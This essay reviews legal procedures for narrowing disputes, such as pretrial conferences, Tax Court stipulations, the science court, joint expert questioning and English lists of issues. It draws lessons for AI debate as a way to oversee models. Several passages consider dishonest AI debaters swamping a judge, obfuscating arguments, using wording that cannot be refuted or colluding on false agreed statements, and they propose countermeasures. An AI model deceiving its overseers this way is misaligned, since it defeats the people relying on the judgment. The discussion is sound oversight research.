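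Walker and Thibaut tried to isolate the effect of naming the issues. They had 144 law students and recent graduates play opposing lawyers for two brothers who were dividing five pieces of inherited land. Each player had a private table showing how much the client valued each possible dividing line. In half of the 72 conferences, the judge began by working out with the players which pieces were most in dispute. Half of the pairs had a high-conflict version of the case, in which the brothers cared most about the same pieces.

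Naming the issues made little difference when conflict was low: 13 of 18 pairs settled with it and 11 without. When conflict was high, 4 of 18 pairs settled with it and 8 without, while 7 agreed on at least some of the land with it and 15 without. Players who had heard the list of issues tended to start with the most contested piece, get stuck, leave it and come back to it. Walker and Thibaut concluded that courts should not require conferences in every case and should try for settlement before discussing the issues.

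This was a bargaining game with no right answer, so it can't show whether a judge would decide better after hearing what the issues are. A judge may well want to start with the most contested point, but starting with the easy points is probably better for getting two debaters to agree on as much as possible.

### What RAND found in the federal courts

By the late 1980s, people complained that federal court cases took too long and cost too much. The Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990 required ten pilot courts to adopt a package of measures, including earlier involvement by judges and limits on discovery (the exchange of evidence). RAND, an American research institute, compared these courts with ten others. In *Just, Speedy, and Inexpensive?*, Kakalik, Dunworth and colleagues (1996) followed a random sample of more than 12,000 cases from start to finish and surveyed the judges, lawyers and litigants.

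The pilot programme had little effect on time, cost, satisfaction or views of fairness. This comparison between courts was the closest the study came to an experiment, but it was a poor test of the measures because the courts barely carried them out. Six of the ten pilot courts planned to sort cases into tracks, such as standard and complex, but only one did so for a substantial number of cases. Judges overwhelmingly said they managed cases the same way as before.

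Individual judges did differ in how they ran their cases, so Kakalik and colleagues used those differences to estimate what each practice did.

| Practice | Time to the end of the case | Lawyers' work |
|---|---|---|
| Judge begins managing the case within six months of filing | About 1.5 months shorter | Median of 95 hours, against 60 without early management |
| Early management that includes setting a trial date early | A further 1.5 to 2 months shorter | No separate figure |
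| Period for exchanging evidence cut from six months to four | About 1.5 months shorter | About 17 hours less |

These results are correlations. The researchers did not assign cases to early management. A judge may step in early because a case already looks troublesome, and lawyers would have worked longer hours on such a case anyway. Kakalik and colleagues adjusted statistically for differences between cases, such as complexity and the amount at stake, but only for those they had recorded. They described their estimates as an upper bound on what courts could expect from using the practices more widely. In a later summary of the study, Kakalik, Dunworth and colleagues (2000) say only that early management "is associated with" higher costs.

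Early management itself plausibly causes some of the extra work, because it brings more meetings, more documents for the court and more travel. Once a judge sets a deadline for exchanging evidence, many lawyers feel they have to start collecting it, even in cases that might have settled without it. Still, management practices accounted for only about 5% of the explained variation in lawyers' hours, and differences among the cases and lawyers accounted for most of the rest. By contrast, management practices accounted for about half of the explained variation in how long cases took.

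Shortening the exchange of evidence looks like the best trade-off in the study, since it was associated with less delay and less work, and lawyers were no less satisfied. But the study did not measure whether the courts reached the right results. Rosenberg (1981), in *Civil Justice Research and Civil Justice Reform*, had pointed out that shortening the exchange may leave lawyers and courts with less information, and that holding down costs can put accuracy at risk. The lack of data on accuracy is a large gap in the evidence for applying these results to AI debate, where accuracy is the main aim.

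The RAND study also provides little evidence about narrowing itself. Within early management, setting dates mattered most, and a judge can set a date without identifying any issues. The New Jersey experiment is much older and covers only one type of case, but it is still the more direct evidence.

### Rule 16.1

The federal courts have extended the idea to multidistrict litigation, in which one judge handles the pretrial stage for many similar lawsuits from different courts, such as claims over the same product. These cases now make up well over half of federal civil cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rule on Multidistrict Litigation's First Steps Goes Into Effect* (2025). The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) adopted Rule 16.1 for them, and it took effect on 1 December 2025.

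Under the rule, the judge should hold an early conference and order the parties to meet and write a report beforehand. Unless the judge orders otherwise, the report must give their initial views on "the principal factual and legal issues likely to be presented". It must also cover how and when they will exchange information about the factual basis of their claims and defences. After the conference, the judge should issue an order that controls the proceedings until the judge changes it.

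Rule 16.1 is much looser than the 1938 rule. The parties give only initial views on the issues, and the text doesn't require the order to limit the case to the issues they name. That is sensible when the parties may still know little about thousands of claims. But the rule says only that the judge "should" do these things, so the judge can choose not to. Crowell & Moring's *FRCP 16.1 Now in Play for MDLs* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, reports that for this reason many of the people involved doubt the rule will change much. The RAND pilot somewhat supports their doubts, since its loosely worded statute let judges carry on as before.

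### A narrowing round for debate

A debate could have a similar conference before the main argument. Each debater would list the opponent's subclaims that it accepts and the disputes that it thinks could change the answer. The accepted subclaims would then bind both debaters, with an exception for clear mistakes, similar to the exception in the original Rule 16. This round might not save the judge time, since pretrial conferences in New Jersey did not, although people had assumed they would.

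The narrowing round itself takes effort, so a fair test would compare the total effort with and without it, counting the judge's reading and questioning and the debaters' work in both the round and the debate that follows. It should record the judge's and the debaters' effort separately because, although a lawyer's hour is expensive, a model's computation may be cheap compared with an hour of an expert's attention. A round that the debaters complete without the judge could be worth having even if it saves the judge only a few minutes. But if the judge has to supervise the round and then sit through a debate of the same length, the result would be the same as in New Jersey.

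The comparison should include a version in which the round is held only at a debater's request. As in New Jersey, a request from one debater would be enough, so an honest debater facing forty trivial complaints could insist on narrowing them. A dishonest debater might ask for the round just to waste time, but a small charge like OpenAI's recursion payments would discourage that. Researchers could also include a third group with no narrowing round, which the New Jersey court would not allow.

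Researchers testing debate can also use questions with known answers and count how often the judge is right, so unlike Rosenberg, they don't need ratings from people who know which procedure was used. They should compare all the debates assigned to each version, whether or not anyone asked for the round, because debates in which someone asks are likely to differ from the rest. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% would take about 900 debates in each group (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). Running that many debates is easy with a model as judge but expensive with human judges.

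Such a test should include both questions with many separable disputes, where narrowing is most likely to help, and questions that depend on one difficult point. Even a successful round would mainly help against swamping, because listing disputes doesn't help locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

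## Compulsory agreement of facts: the US Tax Court and the science court proposal

A debater in a narrowing round has little reason to accept any statement, since doing so may help its opponent. But each refusal leaves the judge with another dispute to work through. At a pretrial conference, the judge mostly relies on persuasion to get lawyers to agree. Under stricter procedures, each side has to accept or challenge the other's statements one by one, and the hearing covers only the challenged ones. The US Tax Court enforces a rule of this kind, and in the 1970s a group of American scientists proposed something similar for disputes about technology.

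### Tax Court Rule 91

The Tax Court hears disputes between taxpayers and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) without a jury. Suppose a photographer deducts the cost of running a car, and the IRS thinks most of the driving was private. The two sides probably agree on many facts, such as what the car cost and that the mileage log is the one the photographer kept. They disagree about whether the log is accurate.

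The U.S. Tax Court's *Rule 91. Stipulations for Trial* requires the parties to stipulate everything relevant that "fairly should not be in dispute", including documents, opinions and how the law applies to the facts. A party that thinks a true fact is irrelevant still has to agree that it is true, but can note its objection. The duty applies regardless of who has the burden of proof, so the IRS can't refuse to confirm the price of a photographer's car just because the photographer has to prove it.

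The parties put the agreed facts in numbered paragraphs, attach the documents, and sign and file this stipulation by the start of the trial. The court then treats it as a conclusive admission and lets a party contradict it only "if justice requires". Nobody can use it against either party in another case.

If one side refuses to discuss a stipulation, or rejects a statement it ought to accept, the other can force the issue:

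1. At least 45 days before the trial session, the party seeking agreement files a motion. It gives the exact wording of each proposed statement, with the sources and reasons for it, and shows that the other side has had access to those sources.
2. The court normally issues an order to show cause at once. This requires the reluctant party to explain why the court should not treat the statements as admitted.
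3. The reluctant party has 20 days to answer. It must list what it does not dispute, separate the accepted and disputed parts of each statement, and offer its own wording where it would accept a variation. It must give sources and reasons for whatever it still disputes.
4. If it does not answer on some statement, or answers evasively, the court deems that statement stipulated.
5. Genuine disputes go to trial. The court does not weigh the evidence at this stage unless some of it is "patently incredible".

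The IRS therefore could not just write "denied" next to the claim that the mileage log is accurate. It would have to give a reason, such as that the log records a long trip on a day when the car was being repaired. One such reason would probably be enough to keep the log in dispute, because the court is not yet deciding who is right.

In *Ratke v. Comm'r*, the U.S. Tax Court called the stipulation process "the bedrock of Tax Court practice". Judges evidently find it worth keeping. But there seems to be no study comparing similar tax cases with and without it, so it is unclear how much trial time Rule 91 saves or whether it affects who wins. Tax disputes may also suit stipulation unusually well, since much of the evidence is in records that both sides can read.

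### Requests for admission and the cost of a wrong denial

Other federal civil courts have a looser version. Under Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, either side may, but need not, ask the other to admit a list of statements. Crushendo's *Rule 36*, a study aid for law students, reprints the drafting committee's explanation that admissions make proof easier on issues that must stay in the case and remove the others. Florida Justice's *FRCP 36 Requests for Admission* explains that a party that does not answer or object within 30 days has admitted the statement, which is then conclusively established unless the court allows the party to withdraw the admission.

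Under Rule 37 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2020), a party that refuses to admit a fact may have to pay the other side's reasonable costs of proving it, including lawyers' fees. Suppose the customer who slipped asks the shop to admit that the floor was wet, the shop refuses, and the customer spends $3,000 proving it. The customer can then ask the court to make the shop pay those costs. The court must agree unless the request was improper, the fact was unimportant, or the shop had reasonable grounds to think it might win the point or had another good reason to refuse. The Tax Court's own rule on requests for admission, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Title 26 USC Appendix IX*, similarly excuses a party that had reasonable grounds to doubt the statement.

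Rule 91 makes a party justify its refusal before the trial, when an agreement can still shorten it. Rule 37 lets the refusal stand and makes the party pay afterwards if the fact is proved, so it saves time only if the threat of paying changes what parties do. Most lawsuits settle before anyone proves the disputed fact, so many wrong denials probably cost the denying party nothing. But a court that waits knows how the evidence turned out, whereas the Tax Court has to judge a refusal from the reasons alone.

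A careful party can still deny nearly everything. Rule 91 requires a reason for each denial, but a large organisation or a language model can produce plausible reasons with little effort, and someone then has to read them all. Arguments about whether a denial is genuine can also grow into a satellite dispute, which is about the procedure rather than the case. In *Ratke*, for instance, the two sides argued over whether one of them had asked too late for an order compelling stipulations.

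Penalties for silence and evasion create a risk that a party will accidentally admit something false. Someone without a lawyer is more likely to miss a deadline than the IRS is. Procedurally Taxing, a blog about tax litigation, discusses one case under the heading "The Danger of Deemed Stipulations". A court can release a party from a mistaken admission, but the party must first notice the mistake and explain it.

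### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment" in 1967, which journalists later named the science court. Kantrowitz thought that scientists who advised governments were mixing factual claims with political and moral preferences (Jurs, *Science Court*, 2010). A task force of advisers to President Ford published a plan for testing the idea, *Science Court Experiment* (1976).

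Under the science court proposal, an expert advocate called a case manager would represent each side of a policy dispute. A neutral referee would run the procedure, and the judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields. The case managers would first turn the dispute into factual questions. In a dispute over nuclear power, they could ask how many cancers a given dose of radiation would cause, but not how many a country should tolerate.

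Each side would then submit statements of fact, and the other side would accept or challenge each one. Unchallenged statements would go straight into the final report. The case managers would debate the rest in public and cross-examine each other. The judges would then give an opinion on each challenged statement or report that the evidence did not support an opinion.

Allan Mazur, a member of the task force, considered the list of accepted facts the most important addition to earlier versions of the proposal. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) argued that this list would be useful even if no hearing followed.

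The referee would have no power to punish anyone, so Mazur tested whether a referee could get hostile experts to produce a workable list at all. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes the test, which concerned a dispute in New York State over whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage power lines harm people. Marino and Becker were the two scientists warning about the lines, and four experts took the other side.

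In their first list, Marino and Becker claimed that such fields can cause biological effects in people, that power lines are likely to do so, and that nobody can show any likely effect to be harmless. Most of the other experts objected that these claims were vague and untestable. To refute the first claim, they would have had to rule out every possible biological effect.

The revised list predicted that people who lived in the field of a specified type of power line for as little as five years would differ from other people in growth, stress, heart and nervous system function, and behaviour. It suggested measurements such as weight, blood pressure and reaction time. Two of the four opposing experts found this specific enough to disagree with. A third still found it almost impossible to judge, because Marino and Becker could always propose another measurement if these showed no difference.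 The fourth did not comment.

The exchange also ended one dispute that rested on a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker believed that one of their opponents thought weak fields could not have biological effects, but that expert told Mazur otherwise. The two sides had been in conflict for about three years with virtually no direct contact.

Mazur and colleagues give other examples of wording that protects a claim from refutation. One scientist proposed the statement that supersonic aircraft would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent", which would be true even if the reduction were tiny. Mazur and colleagues thought that experts under attack often slip into such wording without intending to mislead. Training that rewards winning might well teach an AI debater to use it too.

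A statement can also combine a fact the opponent would accept with one it would not. If the customer asks the shop to agree that "the shop carelessly left the floor wet", the shop has to either deny the whole sentence or admit it was careless. The Tax Court deals with this fairly well by requiring parties to split such statements and offer alternative wording, and a referee could do the same.

### What became of the proposal

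Once the power-line experts had a usable list, those who considered the lines safe refused to debate it. Kantrowitz later ran a few hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth on chemical leaks at Love Canal in New York State and the "Star Wars" missile defence system. Mazur concluded from these trials that opposing experts disagree about less than they think. The few remaining disputes always required new data to settle, so Mazur would have kept the referee and the two lists but dropped the judges.

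The evidence for this is weak. The trials were informal, and supporters of the proposal both ran and described them. Mazur does not report how many statements were accepted or how many hours were spent. The experts were presumably sincere, but in an AI debate, a dispute could remain after the exchange because one debater is lying about something the other knows. A judge might then be able to settle the dispute.

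The full-scale test never took place. By January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed a test, but President Carter took office that month with other priorities. Minnesota's governor suggested a science court for a dispute over another power line, but the two sides never agreed to hold it. According to Jurs, Kantrowitz believed that the threat of a science court had brought experts together to discuss routine breast X-rays for women under 50, after which professional societies changed their advice.

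Critics feared that an official scientific verdict would discourage dissent. They also argued that nobody can separate facts from values, since choosing which factual questions matter is itself a political decision. Mazur replied that the separation had been easy in every trial. That answers only part of the objection, because wording a question neutrally does not show that it was the right question to ask.

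Another obstacle was getting both sides to take part. Mazur found that the side losing the political argument always wanted a science court, while the winning side had little to gain, so it had to be pushed into one. Lawsuits avoid this problem because a defendant who stays away will usually lose. The developers of an AI debate can avoid it by requiring both models to take part.

### Joint statements and joint questioning of experts

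English civil courts regularly use a version of this exchange for expert witnesses. Each side's experts exchange written reports, then meet and produce a joint statement of what they agree on, what they disagree on, and why. The Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016), a report by an official advisory body, quotes a judge calling the joint statement "often one of the most valuable documents in the case". The joint statement is weaker than a Tax Court stipulation because the experts' agreement does not bind the parties without their consent.

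The remaining disagreements can then form the agenda for questioning the experts together, a method that Australian courts developed and lawyers call hot-tubbing. The experts take the oath at the same time. On each issue, the judge asks for their views and lets them comment on each other's answers, sometimes by questioning each other directly. The lawyers then ask about anything the discussion has missed.

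Courts in New South Wales adopted the method partly because months could pass between hearing one side's experts and the other's, and because many experts behaved like advocates. Australian courts usually order a joint statement when they plan to question experts together, but joint statements are not standard in other cases. Judges in New South Wales told the English judge Rupert Jackson that the method worked well and saved money. Their opinions are encouraging, but they are much weaker evidence than an evaluation would be.

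England tested concurrent expert evidence, in which experts are questioned jointly, in Manchester from 2010. *The heat is on* (Pamplin, 2012) describes the interim results, which came from questionnaires in only three completed cases, about the quality of some motor vehicles, damage to a cargo and the position of a boundary. In the boundary case, the judge thought the method had saved as much as half the court time. Most participants saw no significant saving in cost. In the vehicle case, the judge and the claimant's solicitor thought joint questioning had tested the evidence more thoroughly than usual, but the other three lawyers disagreed. The interim report still recommended letting judges order the method without the parties' consent, according to *Concurrent expert evidence hot tubbing recommended as optional procedure* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2012).

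The Civil Justice Council later surveyed people who mostly had experience of joint questioning. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement.

| | Judges (14 replies) | Lawyers (33 replies) | Experts (51 replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It saved hearing time | 100% of those who had used it | 56% | 73% |
| It improved the quality of the evidence | 83% | 84% | 60% |
| It helped the court decide disputed points | 100% | 94% | 71% |
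| It saved the parties money | 33% | 28% | 45% |

Judges also estimated that the method cut expert evidence from two days to four hours in one case, from two days to one in another, and from five days to three in a third. They were guessing how long the evidence would have taken without the method, and nobody compared similar cases with and without it. The Council had sent its survey to about 50 judges, and most did not reply. It warned that judges need more time to prepare for leading the discussion, which in some cases may have outweighed the time saved at trial.

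No one counted how many issues the experts settled. In a competition case between Streetmap and Google, the judge reported that joint questioning led to substantial agreement on the basic economics, but that the experts still disagreed widely about how to interpret some of the data. Another judge told the Council that experts who know they will face joint questioning tend to narrow their differences beforehand. These reports are fairly weak evidence that joint questioning narrows issues, though they fit Mazur's experience with the power-line experts.

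Joint questioning can also favour the more forceful expert. One expert called it almost a case of "who dominates wins", and nearly 40% of the experts said the judge had not asked them and their opponent the same questions. A debate judge should therefore be careful about inferring anything from a concession when one debater is much more persuasive than the other.

### A penalty for unreasonable denial

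In a debate version of these procedures, each debater would number its subclaims and give the evidence for each. The opponent would have to accept each subclaim, accept a reworded version, or deny it and give a specific reason. An evasive answer would count as acceptance, as in the Tax Court. Silence should probably count as acceptance only when the list is short, because a dishonest debater could hide one false subclaim among two hundred and hope that its opponent overlooks it.

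A penalty like the one in Rule 37 would discourage blanket denial. It would apply only if the judge found that the denied statement was true, whereas OpenAI's recursion payments penalized a debater for choosing a dispute whether or not the debater turned out to be right. The size of the penalty, relative to the reward for a correct denial, strongly affects which statements a debater should deny. Suppose a debater gains four points for denying a statement that proves false and loses one point for denying a statement that proves true. It should deny any statement it thinks has more than a 20% chance of being false. If it instead gains one point and loses four, it should deny only statements it thinks have more than an 80% chance of being false, and many false statements will go unchallenged.

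The lower penalty seems better because an honest debater should be able to raise a reasonable doubt without much risk. It would also reduce the need for Rule 37's exception for reasonable grounds, an exception that would give the debate judge another question to decide.

If there are forty denials, the judge could rule on four drawn at random and multiply the points for each by ten, which keeps the average reward for a denial the same. A dishonest debater would then gain little by adding denials to overwhelm the judge. But a random draw may well miss the decisive dispute, so each debater should also be able to choose one denial for the judge to examine.

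This rule could make an obfuscated argument harder to defeat. Suppose the critic knows that exactly one of the three hundred linked estimates behind the bridge design is wrong, but not which one. Each estimate then has a 1 in 300 chance of being wrong. Even under the lower penalty, the critic would gain four points and lose 299 by denying them all, so it does better to accept each one. If those acceptances are binding, the critic has conceded a conclusion it knows to be false.

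The critic therefore also needs to be able to answer that it has no specific objection to a statement but does not accept the argument as a whole. This option resembles the meta-question in OpenAI's rules, which let a debater dispute whether a set of claims supported the conclusion. It would stop the critic from conceding the case by accident, but the judge would still have no way to tell whether the critic was right.

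### When both debaters accept something false

A false stipulation in a lawsuit is often harmless. If a customer sues a shop over a fall and both accept that the floor was wet, the court can settle their dispute on that basis even if the floor was dry. AI debate is supposed to find the right answer, so it can defeat the purpose if both debaters agree to something false.

The zero-sum reward gives some protection, because a debater who knows that a damaging statement is false gains by denying it. But both debaters may be wrong. Two copies of the same model are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. And if a false statement favours neither side, neither has a reason to correct it. Such an error might not affect the verdict, but it would mislead anyone who treated the list of agreed facts as a useful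 result in itself, as Mazur wanted policymakers to do.

Sometimes experts agree only on the wording. The Civil Justice Council warned that a joint report can list points as agreed when the experts actually disagree, and that lawyers' questions might bring out a different view. Its suggested rules let the judge summarise each expert's position and ask the expert to confirm or correct it. Debaters could do something similar by stating what follows from each statement they accept. If only one debater thinks that "the iceberg displaces more water" means the water level rises, their agreement on that statement isn't useful.

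It would be safest for an agreed statement to bind the debaters but not the judge, because in training, unlike in OpenAI's experiments, both debaters may be dishonest. A judge who is free to reject agreed statements could check a random sample of them against other sources. If the judge checks 20 of 200 agreed statements, the chance that the sample includes a false one is about 66% when ten are false, but only 10% when one is. Over many debates, such checks would find a pair of models that often agree on falsehoods, but they would usually miss a single false statement that decides a particular debate.

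## Lists of issues in the English business courts

Once two sides have agreed on everything they can, someone has to list the issues they still dispute. England's courts for large commercial cases have tried to manage whole lawsuits from this list, an approach they turned to after a trial went badly wrong.

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) collapsed in 1991, and its liquidators sued the Bank of England, which had supervised it. A judge of the Commercial Court, which hears large business disputes in London, struck out the claim before trial. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, thought the claim arguable and let it proceed. The claim collapsed after years of preparation and many months of trial. The trial judge later showed that the liquidators' case at trial bore little resemblance to the one they had put to the House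 of Lords, or even to their own pleadings. The Governor of the Bank of England said in a speech that something must be radically wrong with the court's procedures.

Another very long case, about the insurer Equitable Life, had ended similarly. In January 2007 the court's users' committee asked a group of judges, barristers, solicitors and clients to look for remedies. The Commercial Court Long Trials Working Party (2007) decided against a special test for throwing out large cases before trial. Its main proposal was a list of issues, settled by the judge, that would be "the key working document" in every case.

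### What the list was to control

Pleadings had become almost unreadable. One barrister described the pleadings in a case as longer than all of Walter Scott's novels put end to end. Lawyers put evidence and argument into them partly because they feared that an opponent would later object that they had left a point out. The Working Party thought that judges rarely examined a pleading closely except to rule on such an objection. It recommended a limit of 25 pages for each pleading and a separate list for everyday use:

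1. The claimant drafts the list soon after receiving the defence. In all but the most complex cases it should be ten pages or less.
2. The defendant suggests changes.
3. The judge settles the wording with the lawyers at the first case management conference, the English counterpart of an early pretrial conference.
4. From then on, the list changes only with the judge's approval. A party with a genuinely new issue has to apply to add it.

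The list would then shape almost everything that followed.

| Stage | How the parties would use the list |
|---|---|
| Exchange of documents | They say which documents they want on each issue, and why. |
| Witness statements | Headings show which issue each part of a statement concerns. |
| Expert reports | Experts write only about the expert issues on the list. |
| Opening arguments | Written openings follow the order of the list and normally stay within 50 pages. Opening speeches last no more than two days. |
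| Trial | The parties keep an up-to-date record of which points they now agree on. |

Judges could also use the list to find weak claims to dispose of early, or issues to decide before the rest. The Working Party wanted a trial between two parties to last no more than 13 weeks in ordinary circumstances.

A shared list of issues would help partly by making the two sides' arguments comparable. The Working Party described how one side's expert might cover issues A to H while the other side's covered F to W, so that the judge had two opinions on only three issues. A shared list prevents this even if it removes no disputes. In OpenAI's early free-text debates, judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and a fixed list of issues would have helped with that too.

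The model list in the 2007 report is far from a short statement of what matters. It has 31 numbered issues, many in several parts, for a case in which a company bought a business and claims that the seller and the seller's investment bank misled it. Issue 3 is whether a clause in the sale document protects the seller and the bank from liability. If it fully protects them, the negligence claims against them fail, and most of the questions about what they said and knew no longer matter to those claims. But the list does not mark issue 3 as one that could decide those claims, and according to the preface, the order of the issues does not reflect their importance. A list for a debate judge should state, beside each issue, which answer would settle the question being debated.

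The Working Party relied on its members' experience and on 26 papers that interested people had sent to an earlier symposium. It had no measurements of how lists affect the length of trials. The members wanted to avoid moving more costs to the start of a lawsuit, where parties pay them even if the case then settles. About 70% of Commercial Court cases settled before trial, and critics had already complained that an earlier set of English reforms had this effect on costs.

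### Did the list override the pleadings?

Under the 2007 report, once the judge had settled the list of issues, the pleadings would have "only secondary importance", and the court would act on the list if the two differed. Many lawyers in the City of London concluded that a point missing from the list was lost.

Sir Richard Aikens, who had chaired the Working Party, later told a meeting of litigators that they had misunderstood the list of issues. According to the Law Gazette, he called it a practical document whose "sole purpose" was to guide the parties and the judge, whereas the pleadings were the formal document. Lawyers were not meant to "scrabble to fit in all the issues" for fear of losing the right to argue them.

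The lawyers' reaction made sense, because if a judge will ignore whatever is missing from a list, each side has to include every point it might need, and the list becomes as long as the pleadings it was supposed to replace. If the list is only a guide, the parties have less reason to pad it, but they can depart from it, as the BCCI liquidators did from their pleadings. The original proposal included a reasonable compromise, under which a party could object to an unlisted point only if the omission had actually prejudiced that party, for example because it had prepared no evidence on the point.

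A debate could use much the same rule. A debater could raise an unlisted issue late, but the opponent would get extra space to answer it. This would let an honest debater correct an oversight without letting a dishonest one benefit from surprise.

### A search for each issue

The idea next spread to disclosure, the English term for handing over relevant documents to the other side. *English disclosure at a crossroads*, a briefing by the law firm HFW, reports that large companies had complained that the general disclosure rules, Part 31 of the Civil Procedure Rules, cost too much to follow. In January 2019 the Business and Property Courts, which include the Commercial Court, began a pilot that tied the search for documents to a list of issues. Practice Direction 57AD made largely the same rules permanent in October 2022.

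The Working Party had already sketched how this could work in a sample schedule, which continues the dispute over the sale of a business. One row covers whether the seller had to check the sale document for accuracy. The buyer asks for all records of how the seller and its bank prepared that document. The seller thinks this is too wide for the issue but agrees because other issues will need the same records. It objects only to restoring old emails from backups, because that would cost too much. An accountant who is also in the case thinks those emails might show whom the bank relied on, but is content to wait. The judge settles the row by ordering everyone to hand over the records, but lets the seller leave out electronic files from before 2006 and allows the others to ask for them later.

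Under the pilot, the parties draw up a List of Issues for Disclosure. According to Gatehouse Chambers' *The List of Issues for Disclosure dissected* (2019), this differs from an ordinary list of issues because it covers only the key issues that the court will need documents to decide. A pure question of law would therefore normally be left out. The parties then propose one of five search models for each issue, as Addleshaw Goddard's *The Disclosure Pilot* explains.

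| Model | What a party hands over on the issue |
|---|---|
| A | Documents it knows to be harmful to its own case |
| B | Key documents that it relies on, or that the other side needs to understand its case |
| C | Documents that match particular, narrow requests |
| D | Documents found by a reasonable and proportionate search |
| E | Documents found by a wider search, including some that may only lead to other evidence |

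Under every model, parties must hand over documents they know to be harmful. Model D is the closest to the old rules and the one parties use most.

In the case of the wet shop floor, the parties might choose Model D for how long the water had been there and Model B for the customer's lost earnings. They would list the issues, the models and where they keep their data in a form called the Disclosure Review Document, negotiate over it, and take any remaining disagreements to the judge.

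The courts took the list seriously. Simmons & Simmons' *The Disclosure Pilot Scheme* describes a case that had started under the old rules, in which a party asked for specific documents. The judge held that the parties needed a list of issues for disclosure before the court could deal with the request.

### What the users reported

Rachael Mulheron, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, monitored the pilot and sent lawyers a questionnaire in October 2019. The university's *Disclosure Pilot in the Business and Property Courts* records 71 responses, with more than 750 pages of comments. The table gives the main results as reported in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Judicial update on operation of the Disclosure Pilot Scheme* (2020).

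| | Favourable answer | Unfavourable answer | Can't say or too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs overall | Saved: 4% | Not saved: 85% | 10% |
| Accuracy of disclosure | More accurate: 16% | Less accurate: 42% | 42% |
| Burden on the courts | Decreased: 2% | Increased: 71% | 27% |
| Change of culture | Brought about: 6% | Not brought about: 78% | 16% |

The Association of Costs Lawyers reported the first result differently, saying that 85% of respondents thought the pilot had increased the costs of disclosure. That is a stronger claim, because someone who thought costs had stayed the same would also agree that the pilot had not reduced them. The questionnaire also went out only nine months after the pilot began, when lawyers were still learning the rules and few cases could have run from start to finish under them.

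The judges and lawyers supervising the pilot responded by proposing simpler rules. The Disclosure Working Group's *Update on the operation of the Disclosure Pilot Scheme* suggested dropping the list where both sides agreed to use only Models A and B, which require no search.

The Disclosure Review Working Group's *Review of Disclosure in the Business and Property Courts* (2026) summarises 215 responses to a later survey, collected between November 2025 and February 2026, when lawyers had had more time to form a view. Of the respondents, 19% agreed that the reforms had been a success and 64% disagreed. Barristers were the most negative group, with 77% disagreeing. Several questions asked respondents to compare the reforms with the old rules.

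| Under the new rules | Higher | About the same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure's share of the total cost of a case | 67% | 7% | Almost none |
| Number of contested disclosure applications | 47% | 22% | 9% |
| Cost of a recent disclosure exercise | 54% | Not reported | 7% |
| Number of documents it produced | 19% | 27% | 11% |

More than half of the respondents thought they were paying more, but few thought the extra spending had changed the number of documents they disclosed, and 44% could not say whether the number had changed. They most often blamed the higher costs on procedural work, including the Disclosure Review Document. They also reported that more of the cost now came early in the case, which the 2007 Working Party had hoped to avoid.

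Respondents did want to keep the duty to hand over documents that a party knows harm its own case, and they found it useful to see key documents at the start. Some thought that disclosure now suited the size of the case better and focused on the right data sets. Some found that the list of issues focused the search, while others thought that it caused disputes and delay, especially when the parties drafted issues too broadly, too narrowly or too early. Only 13% wanted to keep the rules as they were, but more opposed a return to the old rules (48%) than supported one (40%). The Disclosure Review Working Group plans to simplify the rules and has ruled out a simple return to Part 31.

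These surveys are fairly weak evidence about what the reforms did. The second was an open invitation, which New Law Journal's *Give your views on disclosure in court* (2025) passed on to its readers. People with a complaint are more likely to respond to such an invitation. Suppose only 30% of users disliked the rules, but they were four times as likely to reply as everyone else. About 63% of replies would then be negative, close to the 64% in the survey.

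Even a representative survey could not separate the effect of the rules from the effects of other changes. Companies now keep far more messages and recordings than they did in 2018, so disclosure would probably have become more expensive under any rules. The Disclosure Review Working Group warns that direct comparisons are difficult for this reason. The respondents were also estimating what a case would have cost under rules that many of them had not used in these courts for years. Nobody asked whether trials had become shorter or judgments more accurate, which a designer of AI debates would most want to know.

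Researchers should be able to get better evidence by counting contested applications in court files from before and after 2019, instead of asking lawyers whether there seem to be more. They could also compare costs with those of similar cases in the English courts that still use Part 31. For now, the surveys mostly show that the people who use the list find it expensive and disagree about whether it is worth the trouble.

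### Who frames the issues

The complaints about contested lists point to an incentive problem. The wording of an issue affects what each side has to search for and prove, so both sides have a reason to fight over the wording.

The customer who slipped would like the issue to be "whether the shop had a safe system for dealing with spills". The shop would prefer "whether staff knew about this spill before the fall", because it would then search one morning's messages, when the customer's wording might require it to search years of cleaning records and accident reports. But if the customer's lawyer accepts the shop's wording to save time, the customer loses the argument that the shop was careless because its staff should have noticed the spill, which may be the customer's best.

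A party that asks for a wide search usually doesn't pay for it at the time, so it is tempted to ask. The Working Party's remedy was to let the court require a party that wanted unusually generous disclosure to pay the cost in advance. OpenAI used the same principle with recursion payments, charging debaters for choosing the next subclaim.

The choice of models gives the parties more to disagree about, and each complaint creates a satellite dispute that someone has to rule on. A list of ten issues has ten wordings and ten models to dispute. The New Law Journal reports a survey, commissioned by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal during the pilot, in which most respondents disagreed with their opponents about the model more than half the time and 74% thought the pilot had made litigation more adversarial. Addleshaw Goddard describes a 2020 construction case in which the claimant made requests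 under Model C and the defendant complained that they were far too extensive for that model.

Agreement is harder because the parties have to negotiate the list before they know what documents exist. Neither can tell which wording will turn out to matter, so a cautious lawyer will resist any wording that might conceivably harm the client's case. The 2007 proposals allowed for this with expert issues, which the judge could leave off the list until the parties had exchanged documents and witness statements.

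In 2007 the Working Party predicted that an hour or two of discussion with a judge would be cheaper than long arguments over marginal documents. The discussion itself may still be cheaper, but the Working Party did not count the weeks of negotiation beforehand, when each side prepares its position on every line of the form.

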